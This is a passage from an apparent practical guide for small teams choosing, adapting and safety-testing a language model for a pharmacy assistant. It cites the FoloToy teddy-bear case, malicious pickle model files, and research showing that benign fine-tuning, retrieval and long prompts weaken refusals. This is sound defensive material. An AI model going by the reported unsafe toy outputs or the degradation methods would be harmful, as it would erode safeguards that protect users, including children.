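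OWASP does not make the choice easy for a small team. The 2025 entry also recommends homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, and federated learning, which trains a model across many separate data stores. Neither would have stopped the man, and a six-person firm could lose months on either one. The 2026 edition should make choosing easier, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that it arranges the measures in tiers so that organisations can introduce them gradually.

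From this material the firm could write three guidelines that pass the test:

- Before fine-tuning, the data engineer removes names, addresses, birth dates and order numbers from the old chats, along with rare details that could identify someone. A colleague then reads 300 chats chosen at random. The task is done when the colleague finds no personal data in any of them.
- While connecting the order system, the engineer makes the tool take the customer's identity from the login and never from the conversation. The task is done when an automated test logs in as one customer, asks for another's orders in 50 different ways and gets no record back.
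- Before each release, someone who did not build the assistant spends a day trying to extract other people's data. The task is done when the person has written down every attempt and none has succeeded. If one succeeds, the release waits.

The sample is 300 chats because, if 1% of the chats still contained personal data, a careful reader of 300 random ones would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the true share is below 1%. But if the firm had 40,000 old chats, a share slightly under 1% could still mean nearly 400 chats with someone's details in them. The firm and the pharmacy chain should decide whether that is acceptable before the colleague starts reading.

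### General principles or specific instructions

Deriving those three guidelines from the published advice took some work. People disagree about whether the publishers should have done more of it.

Keeping guidance general makes sense because a single detailed rulebook would fit some products badly. In its roadmap for the framework, NIST describes it as "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic", so that organisations of every size can adapt it. Goh and colleagues show how priorities differ between products. A maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful content, but a wrong technical answer could be disastrous, while the priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot on social media. A test for medical advice would be wrong for a chatbot that teaches biology, since it is meant to answer medical questions.

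General principles also tend to last longer than techniques. "Give a program access only to the data it needs" is older than language models and applies to them unchanged, while an instruction to use a particular filter may be out of date within a year. Some specific guidance lasts longer, though. Nine of the ten headings in OWASP's 2025 list are still in the 2026 list, although excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third. General documents can also change, as the White House's instructions to NIST show.

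Somebody has to turn a principle into actions, and if the publisher does not do it, every team must do it alone. Suppose 1,000 small firms each spend a week working out what "protect personal data" requires of a chat assistant. Together they spend about 20 years of working time and produce 1,000 answers, some of them bad, with the worst likely to come from the teams with the least expertise. Gao and colleagues similarly complain that existing frameworks and question banks favour principles over concrete actions at each stage of development. They accept that principles are useful for abstract and complex parts of the work, and that checklists cannot replace a proper analysis of hazards.

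The case for specific instructions seems stronger for common tasks. Thousands of products have a chat assistant that looks up customers' records, and the safe way to check identity is much the same in all of them. A publisher could say who should build that check, when and how, without knowing whether the customer is buying medicine or shoes. It cannot set the acceptable failure rate, because that depends on how much harm a failure would do. For this reason, Goh and colleagues give no general pass mark and tell organisations to set their own. A publisher can still require the team behind any product to choose its limit in writing before it sees any results, and whether the team did so can be checked.

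Principles are still necessary for cases that no instruction covers. If the invented firm later lets customers send photographs of their prescriptions, a photograph might show another patient's name on a label in the background, which the firm's rules about text will not cover. Someone who understands why the rules exist is more likely to notice the name.

### A starting set for the six-person firm

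The invented firm has no safety specialist and should not try to read everything. Four sources are enough to begin with:

- The OWASP *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, in the 2026 edition, should be the main working document. It is written for developers, and sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency both apply directly to an assistant that can look up orders. The firm can begin with the lowest tier of measures.
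- The NIST generative AI profile is useful as a second check. One person can go through the actions in a day, cross out those that only a model's trainer could carry out and rewrite the ones that remain using the four questions.
- *Measuring What Matters* gives the firm a way to test its own product. The Singapore agency used 1,600 basic test questions and expanded them to 33,600 with templates of common attacks, but the researchers advise starting small. The firm might begin with 100 questions about medicines and personal data.
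- The Partnership on AI's deployment guidance can provide questions for the model's publisher, such as what uses it intended and which limitations it knows about. The firm needs those answers before it commits itself to a model.

The agent list can wait until the assistant can change or cancel orders. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across a whole organisation, can also wait unless the pharmacy chain asks for it. But the firm cannot put off paying for a pharmacist, who would need only a few days to list the most serious mistakes the assistant could make and write the correct answers for the first tests.

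## Choosing a model by its documentation and terms of use

The choice of model decides which faults a team will spend the following months correcting and whose rules it must follow. Developers often go by reputation, as one of Gao's interviewees observed. A small team can choose more carefully in about a week, in five steps:

1. The product lead writes down who will use the product and which outcomes are unacceptable. This is done when the client has agreed to the list.
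2. An engineer reads the model card, the document in which a model's developer states its intended uses, training, test results and limits. This is done when each unacceptable outcome has a relevant test result beside it or the word "untested".
3. The engineer checks where the model's files come from, what format they are in and whether loading them runs any code. This is done when the team has recorded the exact version it will use.
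4. The product lead reads the licence and the usage policy, which is the upstream developer's rules on what others may build. This is done when the team has a written answer to every clause that affects the product, and a dated copy of both documents.
5. The team tries at least two models on its own cases. This is done when it has compared the results with a limit that it set beforehand.

The quick checks come first because any of them can rule a model out. For example, a developer may find within ten minutes that the model card excludes the intended use. The file check has to come before the trial because a harmful file does damage when someone loads it.

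### Users and unacceptable outcomes

A team that opens the model card first tends to read about what the model does well. With a list of unacceptable outcomes in hand, it looks for evidence about particular failures. The invented pharmacy firm might write that its users include people over 80, pregnant women, parents asking about a child's dose and teenagers who find the chat window by themselves. Part of its list could look like this:

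| Unacceptable outcome | What to look for in the model card | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant approves a dangerous combination of medicines | Tests in which the user leaves out an important fact | A high score on medical exam questions, which supply all the facts |
| It gives routine advice to someone who has taken an overdose | Tests on self-harm and emergencies, in the customers' languages | A general statement that the developer tested for safety |
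| It gives a child an adult dose | Any testing with young users or their parents | A minimum age in the terms of use |
| It shows one customer another's order | Nothing, because the firm's own code controls access | Any result for the model alone |

The last row is there to stop the firm from looking for reassurance in the wrong place.

### Reading the model card

A firm choosing a model does best to start with the uses that the documentation or terms exclude. If the model's developer advises against medical use, a firm building a medical product needs a strong reason to continue, and it will have trouble defending the choice after an accident. The firm next needs to know which languages the training data covers and when the data ends, because a model cannot have learned about a medicine that came out later.

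Test results need the closest reading because they may come from a different version of the model. Many developers publish both a base model, which only continues text, and a version trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Safety results for the instruction-trained version do not apply to the base model. Results also may not apply to compressed copies of a model. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Volunteers often make and upload these smaller copies, while the results in the model card usually come from the original.

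The length of the tested conversations matters too. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the American consumer group PIRG (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A refusal rate measured on single messages is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to the fortieth message of a chat. The Miko 3, one of the robots PIRG tested, retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it a duller companion but also gave conversations less chance to drift towards something harmful.

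Many model cards lack the information a safety check needs. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that publishers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The more recent studies by Wan and colleagues and by Ajibode and colleagues also found large gaps, so a team should expect them from both big companies and small publishers.

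When a test result is missing, the team can ask the publisher for it and set a deadline for the reply. EU law requires some upstream developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, which may help. The team can also look for outside tests of the same version. If it still can't find a result, the entry stays "untested", and the team must run the test itself, choose another model or narrow the product. The example firm could narrow its assistant by sending every question about doses to a pharmacist.

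Safety results from another domain may be of little use for judging a product, which is easy to miss when the model card looks complete. A model may refuse nearly every request for help with weapons and still approve ibuprofen for someone on warfarin. Recognising a forbidden subject is a different skill from noticing that an ordinary question leaves out a necessary fact. Developers can compare one of the test questions with a real customer message. If a pharmacist would need different knowledge to answer them, the score is weak evidence of how the product will perform.

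### Model files that can run code

Some model files can run code on the computer that loads them. Older files for PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so an attacker can add one that copies passwords to another machine. It runs with the user's permissions as soon as the user loads the file. The model may then work perfectly, giving the user no sign of the attack.

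The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only the weights and a description of them. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no code for it to run.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default accepted only plain data when loading a file, which makes it safer. But in earlier versions, a maliciously crafted file could run code even when the user had turned this protection on, so using a safer file format is a better defence than relying on the setting.

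A model download can be unsafe even if its weights are in safetensors format. Some models come with Python files that define their structure, and the common Transformers library runs these if the user enables `trust_remote_code`. The weights can also produce deliberately biased output. For example, someone could train a model to recommend a particular brand of painkiller and publish it as a valid safetensors file.

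For the invented firm, the check might take an hour. The engineer follows the link from the publisher's website, since an impostor can open an account with a similar name. The engineer then downloads the safetensors files, leaves `trust_remote_code` off, and records the version identifier and a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). If a model exists only as a pickle file, the engineer can convert it on an isolated machine that has no passwords, customer data or network connection. Choosing another model is usually less trouble, since so many are available in the safer format.

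### Licences and usage policies

A licence sets out what a team may do with the weights, such as modify them or sell a product that contains them, and a usage policy restricts what the product may do. Customers of a hosted model accept both when they open an account. With open weights, the terms depend on the publisher. The Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and lists no forbidden purposes, while Meta's Llama 3.1 licence incorporates a policy that forbids the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine. A fine-tuned copy normally carries the original's conditions, even if the person who uploaded it labelled it with a more permissive licence.

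Terms of use can include special rules for health advice. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's more specific policy of September 2025 requires products that give consumers medical guidance to disclose their use of AI and to have a qualified professional review the output before consumers receive it. Companies revise these policies, so a team should read the version in force when it signs up.

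The work needed to comply with a model's terms can determine a product's design. Suppose a firm ran a pharmacy assistant on a hosted model under a rule like Anthropic's, and 5% of its 20,000 daily messages asked for medical guidance. A pharmacist would have to review 1,000 answers a day. At one minute each, that is almost 17 hours of work, more than two full-time jobs. The firm would do better to let the assistant handle orders and opening hours and pass medical questions to the pharmacy. It could also ask the upstream developer in writing whether quoting a leaflet word for word counts as medical guidance.

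The rules on children differ more between companies. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) compared them in March 2026:

| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for developers whose products reach children |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | The developer must follow policies against exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18 |
| Anthropic | 18 | The developer must add age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product uses AI |
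| Google | 13 | No products directed at under-18s or likely to be accessed by them |
| xAI | 13 | The business terms do not repeat the age limit in the consumer terms |

A team should read even the clauses that seem not to apply to it, such as Google's rule on products "likely to be accessed" by minors. The invented firm makes nothing for children, but a 16-year-old can open a pharmacy's website and ask about acne cream. The rule could therefore cover most shops' chat assistants, and the firm would need to ask Google whether it does before building on Google's models.

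### The FoloToy case

The best-documented test of a usage policy involves Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, from the Singapore company FoloToy. Murray and colleagues bought four toys containing AI chatbots for their 2025 report and were able to test three fully, including Kumma. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could select another model on a web page. FoloToy did not state an age range for the bear or provide a way to set the user's age.

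With GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When they switched it to Mistral Large, a model from another company, it explained step by step how to light a match. In short chats about sex or drugs, Kumma gave some information but then usually steered away from the topic. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it stopped steering away, described sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned.

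The researchers did not count how often these failures occurred, and they point out that the toys gave different answers to the same question. They also think a child would be unlikely to use the words they used. But the test does show that the bear could do things no toy should do.

The other two toys did better but still had faults. Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok, refused most of the dangerous questions and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used models from the same upstream developer as the bear. If it did, the two toys behaved differently largely because of what each toymaker had added. A team that offers a choice of models also has to check each one, because GPT-4o and Mistral Large failed in different ways when running Kumma.

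PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI referred the group to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". It also said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not determine whether toymakers had to use those tools.

The report came out on 13 November 2025. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that within a week OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma. According to Futurism, it then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit of them.

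Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy soon resumed sales of the bear, with stronger content moderation, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". The web page for choosing a model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Despite the headline, neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, citing FoloToy's website, instead reports that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Coze is a service for building chatbots, so knowing that the bear used it is not enough to identify the model that wrote the bear's answers.

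Four months later, in March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the suspension remained in force. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy may have been advertising falsely, opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The last explanation would also make the advertisement false, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model. FoloToy could also have bought access through an intermediary. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

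Kumma itself improved. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that in December 2025 PIRG found the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. The group tested seven AI toys for its next annual report, in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two rivals, GoLabs' panda and Alilo's bunny, failed because they talked explicitly about sex and explained where in the house to look for knives. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after its bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025.

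### How far a contract can enforce safety

OpenAI's quick suspension led the company that sold the bear to stop selling all its products. This happened without a court case or a regulator's order, and few laws could have worked as quickly.

Detection was much weaker. OpenAI said it monitored its services, but it acted after the consumer group PIRG had bought the toy, talked to it and published the results. OpenAI's systems may have flagged some of Kumma's conversations earlier, but if so, OpenAI did not tell PIRG. An upstream developer also sees only text, so unless the toymaker has disclosed what the product is, a five-year-old's question about matches looks much like one from an adult lighting a barbecue.

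Companies could ask for that information at the start. Landymore reports that when PIRG signed up for developer access in early 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI asked no substantive questions about its plans, while Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG still built a simulated teddy bear on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's platforms in less than 15 minutes each. Anthropic's question still has some use, because Anthropic permits products for minors if they have safeguards and can use the answer to identify which customers to watch. But NBC News found that developers who registered as individuals instead of organisations never saw the extra terms for such products.

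Even a good check at sign-up covers only one supplier. FoloToy already offered a Mistral model when OpenAI suspended the company, and FoloToy's site listed Coze soon afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily track such changes. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's, which Google's rules would forbid. These counts are uncertain because some sellers misspelled the names of the products they claimed to use.

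It is hard to tell how much the suspension contributed to Kumma's improvement, because FoloToy also changed its filters and apparently its model, and was under pressure from bad publicity and, in December, from two US senators who wrote to six toymakers (letter reproduced in Fairplay, 2026). The contract was probably one useful pressure among several. Alilo's repeated failure suggests that publicity alone is not always enough, though this comparison covers only two toys.

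Retailers, unlike model companies, can remove a product whatever model it contains. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged in November 2026. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that Amazon went further on 3 December, removing many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones. The pharmacy chain can similarly refuse to put the invented firm's assistant on its website until it has seen test results.

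A downstream team should treat compliance with the usage policy as a condition for keeping access to the model. The supplier's acceptance of a product is very weak evidence that the product is safe. The team also needs a plan for losing access, because a suspension can take effect before the team has fixed the problem. A backup model is useful only if the team has tested the product with it, since an untested replacement may introduce new faults.

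### Hosted or open-weight

The FoloToy case is also relevant to the choice between a hosted model and a downloaded one. An upstream developer that hosts its model can cut off a dangerous product, or a harmless one by mistake, but it can't cut off a product that runs on downloaded weights.

| Question | Hosted by the upstream developer | Downloaded and run by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model's behaviour? | The host, and the team within the limits of its instructions and any fine-tuning service | The team |
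| Who can notice misuse? | Both, though the host may not know what the product is for | Only the team |
| Who receives users' messages? | The team and the host | The team |
| What happens when a new version appears? | The host may retire the old one, and the team must retest | Nothing, until the team decides to switch |
| Who repairs a newly discovered weakness? | The host, perhaps without the team's knowledge | The team, which must install a new version or add its own filter |
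| Who can stop the product? | The host or the team | The team, or whoever controls its servers and sales |

Changing the model version can make a toy better or worse after purchase. Kumma's owners probably benefited when FoloToy stopped using GPT-4o as the default. But the summary of Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that "the bear you buy in November may change by February." A frozen model avoids such changes but keeps every weakness it had when the developer downloaded it.

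Some cloud companies rent out open-weight models. A team that rents a model this way avoids running servers and can move the same weights elsewhere if the cloud company closes the team's account. However, the cloud company's own terms apply, and it handles the users' messages.

A hosted model seems the better default for a team that has nobody to watch for misuse or install fixes. Open weights suit a team that must keep sensitive messages on its own machines or needs to keep the same version for years. The invented firm has a good reason to choose open weights, since its customers write about their illnesses. If it does, one of its six employees must be responsible for reading alerts and have the authority to switch the assistant off.

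### A small test before committing

By this point, the firm might have three candidates left. It writes 60 test questions based on its list of unacceptable outcomes, and a pharmacist provides the correct answers. Some questions are ordinary, such as whether a shop opens on Sunday. Others leave out a vital fact or are written as if by a worried parent at night. The engineer runs the models with the settings customers will get, including the compressed files if the firm plans to use them.

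The firm should ask each question several times because a model's answers vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it. Asking five times lowers the chance to 33%, and ten times to 11%. With five attempts per question, the three models produce 900 answers, which take about 15 hours to read at one minute each. The firm should also add a few conversations of 30 messages or more, since Kumma's worst failures did not appear in short ones.

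Such a test is good for ruling models out but poor for ranking those that remain. One answer that approves ibuprofen for a customer who has mentioned warfarin may be reason enough to drop a model, if the firm wrote that limit down beforehand. But if one model fails two of the 60 questions and another fails five, the difference could easily be luck, and the licence or the quality of the documentation is a better basis for choosing between them.

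The trial is small, so even a perfect result proves little about rare failures. The firm can commit to a model on this evidence, but it must test the finished product much more thoroughly before customers use it.

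## Adapting a model and checking what the change did to its safety

Upstream developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A downstream team can accidentally weaken that behaviour by fine-tuning on harmless examples, adding retrieved documents or writing long instructions. The team may not notice, because teams usually judge an adapted model by how well it does the task they adapted it for. The invented firm would check whether its assistant had become better at tracing late orders, but might never retest how it answers questions about overdoses.

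### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The share with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The team used the recommended training settings for Llama 2, so careless training does not explain that model's result.

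Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Alpaca examples. That model is the same size as the invented firm's. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Version of the model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Score on a general knowledge test |
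|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The last row is more worrying than the second and third. A careful team would probably reject the models in those two rows for their loss of general knowledge alone. The model in the last row lost only three points on the knowledge test, so a team that ran no other test might well release it, even though it gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests.

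Guo and colleagues traced the loss to the model's final layers. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the fine-tuned model, earlier layers still produced a signal in favour of refusing, but a stronger signal in favour of answering overtook it before the output. When the researchers copied the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model at the start of an answer, they restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request but disturbs the last step, which turns recognition into refusal.

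*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and that the new data may resemble the original safety data too closely. Some researchers blame a minority of training examples that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples that conflicted least by one measure. Unsafe answers still reached 53%, compared with 76% for random examples, so choosing examples well seems to reduce the damage but not prevent it.

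When fine-tuning makes a model less safe, unfamiliar data may matter more than training itself. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers to a set of questions than when trained on answers written by people. This was a single experiment on a small model, but the result fits the idea that a new style of answering displaces the old one.

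For a pharmacy assistant, the most relevant evidence comes from medical models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 risky medical questions on subjects such as overdoses and drug interactions. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while three medical models from the same family gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. Different groups made these models with different data, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, comes closer to one. After medical fine-tuning, the safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

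Medical fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made the UltraMedical family, which includes the model with 61.2% unsafe answers, safer and three other medical families less safe. A team therefore has to measure the effect on its own model, with questions from its own product, rather than look it up in the literature.

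### Retrieved documents

Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe, even when the documents are reliable and the weights don't change. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. With the passages, eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful passages explain little of this increase, because the rate was still 7.9% when automated checks had rated the passages as safe.

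An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, although it was instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not directly test, that the model treats the subject as acceptable because a request to summarise sources looks unlike anything in its safety training.

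A later paper, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separated some of the possible causes by giving five open-weight models harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same subject that did not contain it, and with random harmless documents. All five models were least safe when given the answer and safest with random documents, so the extra length alone cannot be the cause. Related documents without the answer made Qwen 2.5 clearly less safe but had little effect on most of the others.

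The invented firm's patient leaflets are accurate and well meant, but they also state how much of a medicine is too much. In the four-condition experiment, two of the five models gave noticeably more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when a document contained the information. The benchmark excludes medical advice, so it doesn't measure how models handle the firm's ordinary questions. The firm should still keep retrieval, because an assistant that guesses at doses would be much more dangerous. On harmless questions, having the right document raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 4.5% to 87.8%.

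Very long inputs can also change how often a model refuses harmful tasks, in ways that are hard to predict. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 10% or roughly 40%, since the paper gives both figures. GPT-5's stayed steady. All of these models are at least a year old, and a newer one might behave in any of these ways.

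### Long custom instructions

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, so teams tend to add a rule after each complaint. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits and required phrases, and checked the answers with a program. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them.

That is a strict standard, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers. The rules also concerned form, not safety, but *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found a similar result with if-then rules added to the instructions of a real game. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that no error appears when a model drops an instruction. If the firm's 60th rule says to ask about other medicines before discussing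 a painkiller, the model could skip that question without anyone noticing.

Adding safety rules may also achieve less than it seems to. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether instructions help a model to tell safe requests from unsafe ones or just make it refuse more of both. They used two measures from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

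- discriminability is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and a higher value means that the model separates the two groups better;
- the response criterion is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a lower value means that it refuses more readily.

Across 13 models, replacing vague safety instructions with explicit ones that included a default for doubtful cases lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while discriminability barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Those averages correspond to a model that refuses 80% of unsafe requests, up from 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones, up from 4.6%. The results for the three most advanced models rest on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence is much stronger for the ten open-weight models.

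Developers also often instruct the assistant to play a character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional roles to seven models. At first, the models became more likely both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. The roles included a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, so a milder character, such as a polite shop assistant with a name, may do less harm.

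A team can keep its instructions short by moving rules into code wherever possible. For example, a program can block an answer that contains another customer's order number more reliably than the 61st rule in a prompt can. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100% in tests. This is easy to try, although Eliav found that moving rules between the standing instructions and the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

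### Screening the new data

Before fine-tuning on any data or indexing it, the team should check it for personal, biased and unsafe content. The invented firm already has a rule for personal data in its old chats. It also needs to find the chats in which shop staff gave wrong advice, since the model would learn to give the same advice.

Suppose that 3,000 of the firm's 40,000 chats mention a medicine. A pharmacist who read one a minute would need 50 hours to review them. The firm could instead leave out all 3,000 and let the leaflets and the pharmacy deal with medical questions. That would save the review time, but the training data would contain no examples of emergencies such as overdoses. The pharmacist's time would be better spent writing a few dozen correct answers for such cases, which the firm can add to the data.

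Biased content is harder to search for because it often becomes visible when chats are compared. For example, staff may have answered fluent customers fully and dismissed those who wrote in broken English. The firm could compare 100 chats from each group and remove or rewrite the dismissive replies.

Automated filters help with obviously unsafe text, but a team should test them first. When Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 explicitly harmful training answers, the tools caught between 17% and 27%. GPT-4, given a written policy, caught all 100. The three tools date from 2023, and current ones may do better. Training on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety, and no filter can prevent that.

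### Changing one thing at a time

Goh and colleagues recommend using the first safety results as a baseline for later ones. For a team that is adapting a model, the work could look like this:

| Stage | Who does what | Done when |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | The engineer runs the safety prompts on the starting model, with the settings that customers will get | Every prompt has a saved answer and a pass or fail |
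| Data preparation | The data engineer screens the new chats or documents | Each file has a record of who checked it and what they removed |
| Adaptation | The engineer makes one change | The log names a single difference from the last tested version |
| Retest | The engineer runs the same prompts, with the same settings and the same scoring | Someone has read every answer whose result changed |
| Decision | The product lead accepts the new version or goes back to the old one | The reason is in the log, and the old version still runs |

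If the firm fine-tunes the model, adds the leaflets and rewrites the instructions in the same week, it will not know which change caused a new failure. Testing each change separately takes longer but helps the team find the cause. The team must also test the final combination, because changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

The old version has to include everything that affects the answers, which means the weights, instructions, document index and filter settings. With LoRA, an engineer can restore the starting model within minutes by removing the added weights.

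Scoring the answers deserves as much care as choosing the prompts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three automated judges and found only moderate agreement between some of them. One judge flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud as unsafe, while another flagged 16.2% of them. A team that switches judges between the two runs could easily mistake a difference between the judges for a change in the model.

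### Working out whether the difference is real

The hypothetical firm has 500 safety prompts, which it builds as part of testing the finished product. It fine-tunes its model on the screened chats, using far less computing than the threshold at which the EU treats a modified model as a new one. The model fails 10 of the prompts (2%) before fine-tuning and 25 (5%) afterwards. Someone at the firm will point out that both rates are small and that the difference could be luck.

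The totals hide what happened to each prompt:

| | Passes after fine-tuning | Fails after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 471 | 19 |
| **Failed before** | 4 | 6 |

The result is the same in both runs for 477 prompts. Only the other 23 provide evidence of whether the new version is better or worse. Results improved on 4 of them and got worse on 19.

If fine-tuning had made the model neither safer nor less safe overall, a changed result would be as likely to be an improvement as a new failure. The 23 changes would then be like 23 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2²³, or 8,388,608, possible sequences of tosses. The number with four heads or fewer is 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855 = 10,903. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives:

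*p* = 2 × 10,903 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0026

A split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and it can be done in a spreadsheet. The firm should conclude that fine-tuning made this model less safe on these prompts.

The same totals could have come from different changes. If the firm had fixed all 10 old failures and caused 25 new ones, *p* would be about 0.017. With no fixes and 15 new failures, *p* would be about 0.00006. A team that kept only the two totals could not tell these cases apart, so teams need to save the result for every prompt.

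The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If 12 of the 19 new failures came from rewordings of one question about paracetamol, those 12 would reflect a single problem, and the evidence of a general decline would be much weaker. Random variation between answers also turns some passes into failures and some failures into passes, which can hide a real decline. The firm can reduce this variation by asking each prompt five times in both runs and counting any unsafe answer as a failure.

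A high *p* would not show that the change was safe. Five new failures with no fixes give a *p* of 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the firm should not release the model if one of those failures is telling a customer on warfarin to take ibuprofen. The pharmacist should read all 19 new failures whatever the value of *p*, preferably without knowing which version wrote each answer.

The result also applies only to the copy the firm tested. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the order of the examples and other chance details. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. If the firm trains its model again, even on identical data, it has to repeat the test.

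### Reducing the damage

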